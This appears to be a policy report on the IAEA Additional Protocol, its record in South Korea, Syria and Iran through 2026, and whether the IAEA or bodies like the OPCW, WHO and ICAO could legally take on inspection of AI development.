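If the pattern is real, any of three explanations would produce the same list. The protocol may deter states that accept it from cheating. States that intend to cheat may instead avoid the protocol, in which case it has deterred nobody and the inspectors are visiting the wrong countries. Or some states that accepted it may be cheating undetected.

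Libya and Iran began their secret nuclear work in the 1980s, before the protocol existed, so avoiding it cannot be why they started cheating. Both signed a protocol after other governments and inspectors had exposed their work or were about to. Syria is a more plausible case of avoidance, but one case is too few to settle the matter. It seems to have begun building its reactor around 2001, when it could already have joined.

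Refusing the protocol can still be informative, depending on how many honest states refuse. Take an invented example in which 2 per cent of all states are cheating and 40 per cent of the cheats join anyway, perhaps because staying out would look suspicious. If 95 per cent of honest states join, the probability that a state outside the protocol is a cheat is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.60}{0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.012}{0.061} \approx 20\%$$

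If only 75 per cent of honest states join, the second term in the denominator rises from 0.049 to 0.245, and the probability falls to about 5 per cent. The cheats behave the same way in both cases, and the probability falls only because more honest states stay outside the protocol.

The guess about how many cheating states join affects the answers less. If none joined, the answers would be 29 and 8 per cent instead of 20 and 5.

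Actual membership, at 76 per cent, is close to the second case, so refusal by a country picked at random is only weak evidence of cheating. It is stronger evidence when the country has a substantial nuclear programme, because most of the honest states outside the protocol are places like small islands, which have nothing to inspect and have never completed the paperwork. Honest refusers with substantial programmes do more to protect a cheat than those small states do. As long as Brazil stays out on principle, any other government can stay out and give the same reasons. If Brazil and Argentina signed, the remaining refusals would look more suspicious, even if nothing had changed in the countries still refusing.

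## Has the protocol exposed hidden activity, and what happened when Iran stopped applying it?

The protocol has helped to expose secret nuclear work in South Korea and Iran, though much of that exposure depended on other kinds of evidence. In both countries, the work had ended by the time inspectors learned of it. There is no public case of inspectors using the protocol to catch a weapons programme in progress.

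In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the protocol and ended the extra monitoring under its 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors could still count the enriched uranium in Iran's declared plants, but they lost track of its centrifuges. Since the war of June 2025, they have not been able to count most of the uranium either.

### How the Agency reaches the broader conclusion

In most countries inspectors expect to find nothing, and the protocol provides reassurance. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the Agency will conclude each year, at most, that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a state that also has a protocol in force, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no indication that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

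For each state, a team of inspectors and analysts compares the government's declarations with inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images, trade reports, scientific papers and information from other governments, and looks for inconsistencies. A mine may produce more uranium than the country's plants use, for example, or a laboratory may publish research that the government never mentioned. The team then asks for an explanation or a visit. Senior staff review its findings, and the Director General reports the results to the Board the following year.

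A finding of "no indication" does not prove that a country has no secret programme, and its value as evidence depends on how likely inspectors were to notice one. If they would notice half of all secret programmes, the finding roughly halves the odds that the country has one, but nobody knows the real proportion.

In its Safeguards Statement for 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. It was still looking for undeclared material and activities in 61 others. The figures for 2025 are almost the same, with 75 states having the conclusion and 63 waiting for it, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Only 54 per cent of the states that have accepted the full protocol have therefore received the conclusion it is meant to support.

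The Agency has no deadline for reaching the conclusion. Australia waited about three years. Morocco brought its protocol into force in 2011 and first received the conclusion for 2024. The United Arab Emirates had a protocol from 2010 and built four power reactors while it waited. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that 2025 was the country's fourth year with the conclusion, so it must have waited about twelve years.

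The Agency has to draw the conclusion again every year, and a state can lose it through no fault of its own. Ukraine has lost it because the war with Russia stops inspectors from checking some of the country's declared material. The Agency still found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme.

### Fewer routine visits

A state with the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, under which the Agency carries out fewer routine inspections because it is confident about the country as a whole. According to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, 71 of the 75 states had done so by 2024.

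Most of the saving comes from used reactor fuel. It contains plutonium, so under the ordinary rules inspectors check it about every three months. But a government that diverted used fuel would still need a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. If the Agency is confident that the country has no secret reprocessing plant, it can accept a later discovery of missing fuel, so it extends the interval to a year. A country with twenty power reactors might then receive about twenty scheduled visits a year instead of eighty, plus a few surprise ones. The Agency doesn't extend the interval for separated plutonium, which a state could turn into a weapon in weeks, so the saving is proportionately smaller for a country with a large reprocessing industry.

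Visits under the protocol, called complementary accesses, take up little of the time this frees. Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), and the Agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The 3,000 include routine inspections and checks of plant designs as well as complementary accesses, which probably number on the order of a hundred a year. Protocols are in force in more than 140 states, so the average state receives less than one such visit a year. That weakens the complaint that the protocol is a heavy burden on industry. It also means that the Agency's confidence about most countries comes mainly from the work of analysts in Vienna.

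### The quarrel over the state-level concept

Around 2012 the Secretariat set out to plan inspections in a similar way in every country, including those without a protocol. Under this "state-level concept", staff would identify how a particular state could obtain material for a bomb, such as by diverting used fuel to a secret reprocessing plant or buying centrifuges abroad. They would estimate how long each route would take and concentrate on the most plausible ones. Under the older approach, two identical reactors received much the same inspections even if their countries' other capabilities differed.

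Russia led the opposition, and Brazil, Argentina and Iran were among the governments that shared its doubts. They argued that the Board had never approved the concept and that the Secretariat was giving itself a wider role without a mandate. They also feared that judgements about a whole country would become political and rely on intelligence from Western governments. The Secretariat explained the concept in a 2013 report, which did not satisfy the critics, and again at much greater length in 2014 after months of consultations. It promised that the concept created no new rights or duties and would distinguish between states only on listed technical grounds, such as their fuel cycle, the quality of their nuclear accounting and their cooperation with inspectors. In September 2014 the Board took note of the paper, as it had done in 1995 to let Part 1 of Programme 93+2 go ahead.

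The Secretariat had the better legal argument. The concept governs how it uses visits that states have already agreed to, and under paragraph 81 of INFCIRC/153 it must consider the character of a state's fuel cycle when deciding how often to inspect. But the critics were right that the staff gained discretion. The staff must judge which route to a bomb is plausible for Brazil, for example, and Brazil can't easily check how they reached that judgement. The European Union still supports the concept, but in June 2026 it told the Board that it looked forward to more information.

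### South Korea's lasers and plutonium

South Korea's protocol came into force on 19 February 2004. On 23 August, with its first declaration, the government told the Agency that scientists at KAERI, the state atomic research institute, had secretly enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists had vaporised uranium metal and used lasers tuned to affect only the uranium-235 atoms, which they could then collect. In three experiments in early 2000, they started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced 200 milligrams enriched to 10.2 per cent on average, and up to 77 per cent. This contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity.

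The Agency asked South Korea to allow voluntary visits to the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and the government refused both times. In March 2004, with the protocol in force, inspectors visited the centre. South Korea did not let them take swabs until it had submitted its declaration, and it continued to say that the laser programme used no nuclear material. The government later said that it had discovered the experiments only in June. That may be true, since the report describes about fourteen scientists working with only the approval of KAERI's president. Either way, officials had to describe the laser research in writing by a fixed date, knowing that inspectors would then take swabs.

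The inspectors then visited companies that made laser parts, a chemical plant and a former coal mine. They learned that KAERI had made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s. The August declaration had left out some of this work, and South Korea acknowledged it only after the inspectors came across it.

The plutonium was discovered differently. In November 1997 the Agency found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in swabs from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul. The technique was new, and the staff treated the result cautiously. They raised it with South Korea in December 1999 but got no admission. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. On 31 March 2004 the government admitted that scientists had irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in 1981 and extracted plutonium from some of it in 1982. The fuel had contained about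 0.7 grams of plutonium, and South Korea thought less than 40 milligrams of that had ended up in the solution. In 1983 South Korea had reported the fuel to the Agency as discarded and never irradiated.

The Agency had taken those swabs at a declared site under the old safeguards agreement, so the discovery did not depend on the protocol. The confession came six weeks after the protocol took effect, and the protocol may have hastened it. A third secret, an attempt at chemical enrichment between 1979 and 1981, emerged because the Agency asked about something in open sources. The product contained 0.72 per cent uranium-235, barely more than natural uranium.

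South Korea should have reported all of this under its original agreement. The protocol added a deadline and a right of entry, and the laser work is still the best example of the protocol exposing something a government had denied. The Agency could not settle everything. KAERI had dismantled its uranium laboratories in 1994, so inspectors could not confirm how much metal it had made. Samples that supposedly came from the coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, which no mine produces. But South Korea cooperated, and by 2008 the Agency had drawn the broader conclusion for it.

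### Syria's reactor

Syria had no protocol. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the desert near Deir Ezzor. The Agency did not learn that it had probably been a reactor until April 2008, when the United States presented its intelligence. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, criticised Israel for bombing first and the United States for sharing what it knew so late.

Inspectors visited the Syrian site once, in June 2008. Syria had already cleared away the ruins and put up another building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused a second visit and access to three other places that the Agency thought might be connected. In 2011 the Agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance. The Agency never demanded a special inspection.

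The rest became known after Bashar al-Assad fell. In July 2026 the new government reported about 73 tons of undeclared natural uranium metal, or about seven significant quantities, of which 55 tons was in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Fares (2026), writing for the Syrian state news agency in *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file, opens new phase of cooperation*, reports that Grossi, the present Director General, visited Deir Ezzor on 16 August, and that Syrian and Agency experts began removing the reactor's remains from under reinforced concrete. The Agency could now "establish" that the old government had hidden a reactor under construction, a fuel plant and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

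A protocol would probably not have revealed the reactor before 2007. Syria was already breaking its safeguards agreement by hiding it, and would presumably have left it out of the longer declaration a protocol requires. Inspectors needed someone to tell them about the building, and the governments that could have done so kept quiet. After 2008 a protocol would have mattered more. The Agency could have given 24 hours' notice and asked to take swabs at the three other places, and a refusal would have been a breach in itself. Instead the question stayed open for fifteen years, and inspectors had not counted 73 tons of uranium in the country.

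### Iran accepts, stops and accepts again

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water project at Arak. Inspectors asked to take swabs at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop where Iran had tested centrifuges without reporting it. Iran kept them waiting for months while it refurbished the building. When inspectors took the samples in August 2003, they still found particles of highly enriched uranium. The Agency later traced much of this contamination to second-hand equipment from Pakistan.

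Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily for a little over two years. This let inspectors ask to see centrifuge workshops and other places they had no routine right to visit. The results were mixed. Iran knocked down the buildings at one suspected site, Lavizan-Shian, and removed soil before inspectors arrived in June 2004. In February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol within days.

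Over the next decade inspectors continued to visit Iran's declared plants. In September 2009 Iran told the Agency about a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, that the Agency had not known about. A few days later the United States, Britain and France announced that they had known of it for some time. It is hard to say whether the protocol would have helped inspectors find the plant sooner, because a tunnel entrance would not have looked suspicious to anyone who didn't know what was inside.

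Iran started applying the protocol again on 16 January 2016, this time provisionally, under its July 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted limits on enrichment and much more monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran was supposed to seek ratification of the protocol by October 2023, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran never ratified the protocol.

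The most productive use of the protocol in Iran began after Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. That year, Israel's prime minister publicly named another building, at Turquzabad, as a secret store. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. In January 2020 they asked to visit two more undeclared places. Iran refused, saying that the Agency had no right to base requests on fabricated intelligence about events long past. The Board called on Iran in June to grant access, Iran agreed in August, and inspectors took samples at one place that month and at the other in September. Both sets of samples contained processed uranium.

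The protocol provides for access on 24 hours' notice, but inspectors in Iran waited more than seven months. They still found uranium particles at places where the relevant work had probably ended around 2003, and Iran's explanations did not convince the Agency. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment. In the resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Agency concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had used undeclared material in it. The Agency could not have reached that conclusion through routine inspections, which would never have taken inspectors to those places.

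### What inspectors lost in February 2021

In December 2020, days after the assassination of the physicist who had led Iran's earlier weapons work, the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the protocol unless other countries lifted their sanctions. Iran stopped applying it on 23 February 2021. Iran ended several arrangements at once, so people often attribute the loss of monitoring to the end of the protocol when some of it came from ending measures under the nuclear deal.

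| Source of the inspectors' rights | What they lost |
|---|---|
| Additional protocol | Iran's yearly reports on buildings, mines, research and manufacturing; short-notice visits to undeclared places and to other buildings on nuclear sites |
| 2015 nuclear deal | Continuous monitoring of new centrifuge rotors, stored centrifuges and yellowcake; live readings of enrichment levels; daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz on request |
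| Revised rule on design information | Notice of a new plant as soon as Iran decided to build it |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Nothing at this stage: inspectors went on visiting declared plants and measuring the uranium in them |

Iran's obligation to give early notice of new plants came from the Subsidiary Arrangements to its safeguards agreement. The IAEA says a state can't suspend these arrangements on its own, but Iran disagrees.

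The difference between the protocol and the deal is clearest for centrifuges. The protocol obliges a state to declare a rotor workshop and lets inspectors visit to resolve an inconsistency. Under the deal, cameras recorded the workshops continuously, so the Agency knew how many rotors Iran had made and where they were. From February 2021 Iran withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras. The Agency said it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had.

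Iran took its most alarming step openly, in declared plants where inspectors measured the product. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which no country without nuclear weapons had done before. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. Natural uranium contains about 14,000 other atoms for every 100 atoms of uranium-235. At 60 per cent there are only 67 others, and at 90 per cent, roughly the level for a bomb, there are 11. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60 per cent material, containing some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Agency knew this figure without the protocol because ordinary safeguards work well for counting declared material.

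The IAEA could not say whether Iran had a small enrichment plant elsewhere, with centrifuges that nobody had counted since 2021. That possibility makes a missing stock of 60 per cent uranium more dangerous, because Iran could enrich the uranium further at such a plant.

### From the Board's finding to the missing stockpile

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The German broadcaster DW reported 19 votes in favour, three against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstentions. Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment site. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the resolution described the non-compliance as a failure to answer safeguards questions that had been open for more than six years. Those questions came largely from samples that inspectors took under the protocol, but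 the breach was of the older safeguards agreement, which still bound Iran after it stopped applying the protocol.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in, striking the enrichment plants. The war lasted twelve days. The Agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July a new Iranian law made every inspection subject to approval by the country's Supreme National Security Council.

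Several attempts to resume inspections failed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume them (IAEA, 2025). Later that month the UN sanctions that the nuclear deal had suspended came back into force, and Iran said the Cairo agreement no longer held. By November inspectors had nonetheless returned to many of the plants that the attacks had not hit. A second war broke out on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped until early June, when the Agency visited the Bushehr power station. That month Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. Grossi expected inspections to follow, but an Iranian diplomat said they would come only after a final deal (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026).

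On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to three to tell Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and on 9 September it voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) compares this with the first such report, in 2006, after which the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. According to the article, action is unlikely this time because Russia and China, which can veto it, reject the Board's decision. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) asked Iran to resume applying the protocol and to ratify it, but most of its demands concerned the basic safeguards agreement.

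Little had changed by early December. Grossi told the Board's November meeting that Bushehr was the only place in Iran his staff had inspected in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Inspectors have not been inside the bombed plants since June 2025, and Iran has not said what became of the 440 kilograms. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, and the Agency is "increasingly concerned" about it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

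Iran blames the attackers for the disruption, and its ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. He had told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed plants was impossible. The disruption did begin with the attacks, and Grossi called the first suspension inevitable, but the attacks don't explain why the disruption has lasted. Grossi says there is no technical obstacle to a visit, and Iran could report where its uranium is without letting anyone into a damaged building.

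Governments that fear attack may now be more careful about what they show inspectors. Iran let inspectors measure its uranium for years, and two countries then bombed the plants where they had measured it. Iranian officials said the Agency's report had prepared the ground for the attack. There is no good evidence that hiding the plants would have protected them, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor even though it was secret.

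### Delay, weapon design and borrowed intelligence

Critics of the protocol say that inspectors still have to negotiate access, and the cases of South Korea and Iran support them. South Korea allowed a visit but no swabs, and Iran refused access for most of 2020. Supporters reply that the Board can see such delays and act on them, and that uranium particles are very hard to remove. This is a good answer except at places like a rotor workshop, where uranium may never have been handled and which a government could empty in a week.

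Weapon design is even harder to check. From 2012 the Agency pressed Iran for access to a building at the Parchin military base where it suspected tests of high explosives. Inspectors got there only in September 2015, after Iran had done extensive construction work around it, and Iranian staff took the samples while the Agency watched. That December the Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a weapon before the end of 2003, and that some work had continued until 2009. The 2015 deal banned activities such as simulating nuclear explosions on computers, but didn't specify how inspectors should check for them. The usual defence is that inspectors should watch the nuclear material instead, but this is less reassuring now that they no longer know where Iran's highly enriched uranium is.

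The third complaint is that the Agency depends on outside intelligence. Exiles revealed Natanz, Western governments found Fordow, the United States supplied the pictures of Syria's reactor, and Israel identified Turquzabad. The Agency cannot run spies, and no government would sign a protocol if it did. But it can test the tips it receives. In March 2003 it showed that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and in Iran it found uranium particles where the stolen papers suggested it might. Iran called the intelligence fabricated but has never convincingly explained the particles.

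Even tips that prove accurate can be a biased sample. Governments pass on what they know about their enemies and tend to keep quiet about their friends, so an Agency that relied only on tips would find most of its violations among the enemies of countries with good intelligence services. South Korea, an American ally, is a counterexample. The Agency traced its plutonium from two particles on a swab and its chemical enrichment from open sources.

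## Could the IAEA or another existing body take on AI inspection without amendment?

Under its present Statute, the IAEA could not inspect AI, except where the AI is part of nuclear work. The Additional Protocol needed no amendment because the Agency already had legal authority over the whole field of atomic energy and lacked only the consent of individual states. Even if a government invited the Agency to inspect AI in its data centres, the Agency would have no legal power to send inspectors.

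No existing body has both a mandate that covers advanced AI and staff able to inspect it, although several organisations have gained new powers faster than the IAEA did, and some have a better claim to deal with AI.

### What the Statute allows

Under Article II of the Statute, the IAEA exists to enlarge "the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". Article III lists seven functions. Six mention atomic energy, and the seventh only lets the Agency acquire buildings and equipment for carrying out the others. Atomic energy was a broad enough field in 1997 to include a workshop with no uranium in it, but it does not include a company training a language model.

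Article III.B.1 would not let the Agency enforce a disarmament treaty on military AI, though someone could argue that it does. The clause requires the Agency to act in conformity with UN policies on "safeguarded worldwide disarmament" and with any international agreements that result from them. But it opens with the words "In carrying out its functions", so it governs how the Agency does its existing work and does not give it new functions.

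If the Agency inspected AI anyway, with the host government's consent, it would face practical problems as well as legal ones. Article XV gives staff the immunities they need to exercise "their functions in connection with the Agency". If AI inspection is not one of those functions, an inspector who copied a company's files might have no protection if the company sued. Other members could refuse to pay for the work. The host state could also reject an unwelcome finding on the ground that the Agency had no authority to make it.

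### The argument from implied powers

Supporters of a wider role for the Agency could cite an International Court of Justice opinion on the UN's powers. After an armed group in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in September 1948, the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from the responsible government, both for its own loss and on behalf of a victim's family. The UN Charter gives the organisation no express right to bring a claim for a victim.

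In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the UN could bring claims on behalf of its agents, because it has powers that its Charter confers "by necessary implication, as being essential to the performance of its duties". The UN sends people on dangerous missions, and they must be able to rely on it for protection, because an agent who had to depend on his own government might lose his independence. The UN also could not work effectively if every claim required joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries.

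The same reasoning would give the IAEA some authority over AI. An enrichment plant might use an AI system to keep its uranium accounts or select which camera footage to store. An inspector who relies on those records needs to know how the system produces them and whether the operator can make it leave things out. Examining that software is plausibly essential to a duty the Agency already has. This authority would not extend to a model the same company is training that could help people carry out cyberattacks, because that model has no bearing on the uranium.

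A bolder version of the argument would extend the Agency's remit to almost anything, because almost anything can help a nuclear programme. It holds that the Agency can't do its nuclear job without inspecting AI in general, since advanced AI could help a government design centrifuges or hide a nuclear programme. Nobody thinks the Agency may regulate banks, although they could help a nuclear programme too, as could universities and machine-tool makers.

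Supporters can also point to the Agency's current work, since the 1949 opinion allows that an organisation's functions may be "developed in practice". The IAEA runs projects on diseases that spread from animals to people and on plastic pollution, though its Statute mentions neither subject. Around 100 countries have expressed interest in the plastics project, according to the IAEA.

But both projects use nuclear techniques, such as using isotopes to trace where plastic goes in the sea, and promoting practical applications of atomic energy is part of the Agency's job under its Statute. Using X-rays or neutrons to look inside a sealed server would arguably be a nuclear technique too. That argument might let the Agency lend a machine and an operator to another inspectorate, but it would not let the Agency judge whether a country had kept a promise about AI.

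### When the World Health Organization went too far

In 1996, the Court dealt with an organisation that had overreached, the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO's assembly had asked the Court in 1993 whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The WHO had published serious work on those effects, and its experts had concluded that no health service could cope with a nuclear war, so only prevention would help.

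In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice refused, by eleven votes to three, to answer the World Health Organization (WHO)'s question about whether using nuclear weapons was lawful. The Court relied on the principle of speciality, under which an international organisation, unlike a state, has only the powers that its members gave it for a particular purpose. The WHO may study and treat the effects of nuclear weapons, but it would do the same work whether or not their use was lawful, so the Court found that the question of lawfulness lay outside the WHO's activities.

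Several of the judges' other points bear on the IAEA:

- An organisation cannot acquire a subject merely by showing that the subject affects its aims. If it could, the judges thought, the idea of a specialised agency would mean very little.
- A majority vote does not cure a lack of competence. The WHO's assembly had followed its own voting rules correctly, and this made no difference.
- A resolution that members adopt over opposition, the first time a subject comes up, does not count as established practice.

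The IAEA's position is somewhat better than the WHO's was. It is not formally a UN specialised agency, and its Statute mentions disarmament, so the Court's remark that armaments are the UN's responsibility would carry less weight. The principle of speciality still applies, however. The Court's opinion is not binding, but a government that opposed an AI role for the Agency would certainly cite it.

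An organization's practice can change what its founding treaty means if members accept the practice widely enough. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members for most decisions, yet the Council has long adopted decisions when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in 1971. The IAEA's members could in theory extend the Statute to AI in the same way. This would require no ratifications, but it would need wider agreement than an amendment, because two-thirds of the members can amend the Statute over the objections of the rest, while a few determined objectors can prevent a practice from being treated as that of the membership as a whole.

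The Agency could try to settle the matter by asking the Court, but Article XVII of the Statute limits it to questions within the scope of its activities. In 1996 the Court ruled that the WHO could not request an interpretation of even its own constitution on a matter outside its functions. If AI inspection is outside the IAEA's competence, the Agency may therefore be unable to ask the Court about it.

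### A data centre beside a reactor

The Agency's inspectors may nonetheless end up inside AI data centres, because companies have begun to put these centres next to nuclear power stations. In 2024 Amazon bought a data-centre campus beside the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania.

A similar arrangement could exist in a country with a full additional protocol, where a 1,000-megawatt reactor sends 300 megawatts by direct cable to a building full of AI chips. Inspectors' access to the building would depend first on whether it stands on the reactor's "site", which Article 18 of the protocol defines as the area the state marks out in its design information for the plant.

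If the data centre is inside that area, the state must describe the building and its use, and inspectors may visit it without grounds for suspicion, sometimes at two hours' notice. A company that wants to keep foreign inspectors out of its server halls therefore has an interest in where the government draws the boundary.

If the building is just outside, the Agency has a weaker argument. A site also includes installations beside the plant "for the provision or use of essential services", and the data centre does use the reactor's electricity. But the definition's examples are hot cells, waste stores and buildings connected with nuclear manufacturing, and if buying electricity were enough, an aluminium smelter on the same cable would count too. A pumping station that cooled both the reactor and the servers would be a better candidate, but even if it counted as part of the site, the server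 hall probably would not.

Inspectors would need a specific nuclear question to resolve before entering a data centre ten kilometres from a nuclear site, as they would for any other building in the country.

Once inside a data centre, IAEA inspectors could look around, take swabs that might reveal uranium, measure radiation and apply seals. They would be looking for signs that the building was not really a data centre, such as thick shielding, a ventilation stack or a room missing from the plans. An AI inspector would instead want to know how many chips there were and of what type, what programs they had run, who had used them, and whether anybody had trained a model larger than the rules permitted. The protocol gives the Agency no right to this information. The company could ask for managed access and cover its screens and racks, provided inspectors could still satisfy themselves that there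 was no nuclear material behind them.

The inspectors would incidentally learn a little about AI. They could estimate how many chips the site can power from the size of the power cable. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 300 megawatts can supply about 200,000 chips. But Article VII of the Statute bars staff from disclosing industrial secrets they learn on duty, so they could not pass on what they had seen to a separate AI inspectorate.

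The position is different if the chips are used for nuclear work. For example, if the government funds a project there that uses AI to develop a better centrifuge, the state must declare it as enrichment research, even though no uranium is involved. If the Agency then found an inconsistency, it could ask to visit, but its inspectors' radiation detectors and sample bags would be of little use in a hall of servers. The inspectors could question the government but would have no right to search the computers.

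The largest AI data centres are mostly in the United States and China, which weakens even this accidental access. The American protocol contains the national security exclusion, and China's covers only its dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Inspectors have the widest rights mostly in countries where nobody is training the most advanced models.

### What the IAEA wants for itself

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean a new organisation modelled on the IAEA. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, repeated the call at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (Kalak, 2026, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*). The IAEA itself has shown no wish to take on AI inspection.

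Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He thought the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to take in what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone to put it all in one bag and pretend to manage it. He preferred a practical approach, with some common criteria and work with the leading companies to secure certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. RIA Novosti's headline, that Grossi opposed global control of AI, goes somewhat further than his words.

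Grossi's argument from complexity is not very convincing, because IAEA inspectors don't understand everything that happens in nuclear laboratories either. They watch a few things that matter, chiefly uranium and plutonium, and the question for AI is whether something similarly countable exists. His point about companies is better. Private firms develop most advanced AI, and an agreement with a government is of limited use if the government doesn't know what its companies are doing.

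The Agency has plans for AI both as a customer for nuclear power and as a tool. In December 2025 it held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy in Vienna. Data centres accounted for 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity demand in 2024, and forecasters expect this to double by 2030, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. The IAEA called the AI industry one of the "prospective protagonists" in nuclear power in its announcement, *International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy*. Grossi spoke beforehand of an "incredible opportunity" for the two industries to help each other, the IAEA reported. The Agency is also developing machine learning to make its safeguards more efficient, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence*.

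The IAEA hopes to see reactors built for AI companies, so inspecting those companies would put it in an awkward position. It has faced a similar tension since 1957 because it both promotes nuclear power and polices it. That tension has not obviously corrupted its inspectors, but it is a reason to hesitate before creating the same arrangement again.

### Votes, opt-outs and agreements

Other organisations have expanded their work without amending their founding treaties. The quickest did so by a vote.

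The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged chemical attacks. For years its investigators could establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who. A joint team with the UN could name those responsible in Syria until November 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in the Security Council. In June 2018, Britain and its allies called a special session of the OPCW's member states, which voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

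Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the new task required an amendment. The majority relied on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans any use of chemical weapons and requires the conference of member states to promote the treaty's purpose. The majority had the better case, because finding out who broke a ban is much more closely related to enforcing it than AI is to atomic energy. In April 2020 the new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017.

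The vote changed what the staff could do with evidence, but it did not give them more access. Syria refused to cooperate with the team, which had to rely largely on witnesses, samples and documents from elsewhere. A majority vote can widen an organisation's tasks more easily than it can get inspectors into a country that does not want them.

The WHO has a different shortcut. Under Articles 21 and 22 of its constitution, its assembly can adopt regulations on a few listed subjects, such as the international spread of disease, and these bind every member that does not reject them in time. The assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not opted out. The United States rejected them in July 2025.

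Under this rule, a government that does nothing is bound by the change instead of holding it up. The IAEA has waited more than 25 years for governments to accept an amendment about Board seats, whereas WHO members that did nothing were bound within sixteen months. But the regulations do not provide for inspectors. If the WHO hears a rumour of an outbreak, it can ask the government to confirm or deny it, but it can do little more. The listed subjects also don't cover AI inspection. The founders of a new AI organisation could copy the opt-out, but an existing organisation can't use one unless its constitution already provides for it.

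Aviation is the most useful of these precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards, and for half a century it largely trusted governments to follow them. In the early 1990s the United States began to assess how well foreign governments supervised their airlines, and it restricted flights from countries that failed. ICAO started its own assessments in 1996, for governments that asked for them. In 1998 its assembly created a universal programme of regular audits, to begin in January 1999, and urged each state to sign a memorandum agreeing to them. By 2004 ICAO had audited about 180 states.

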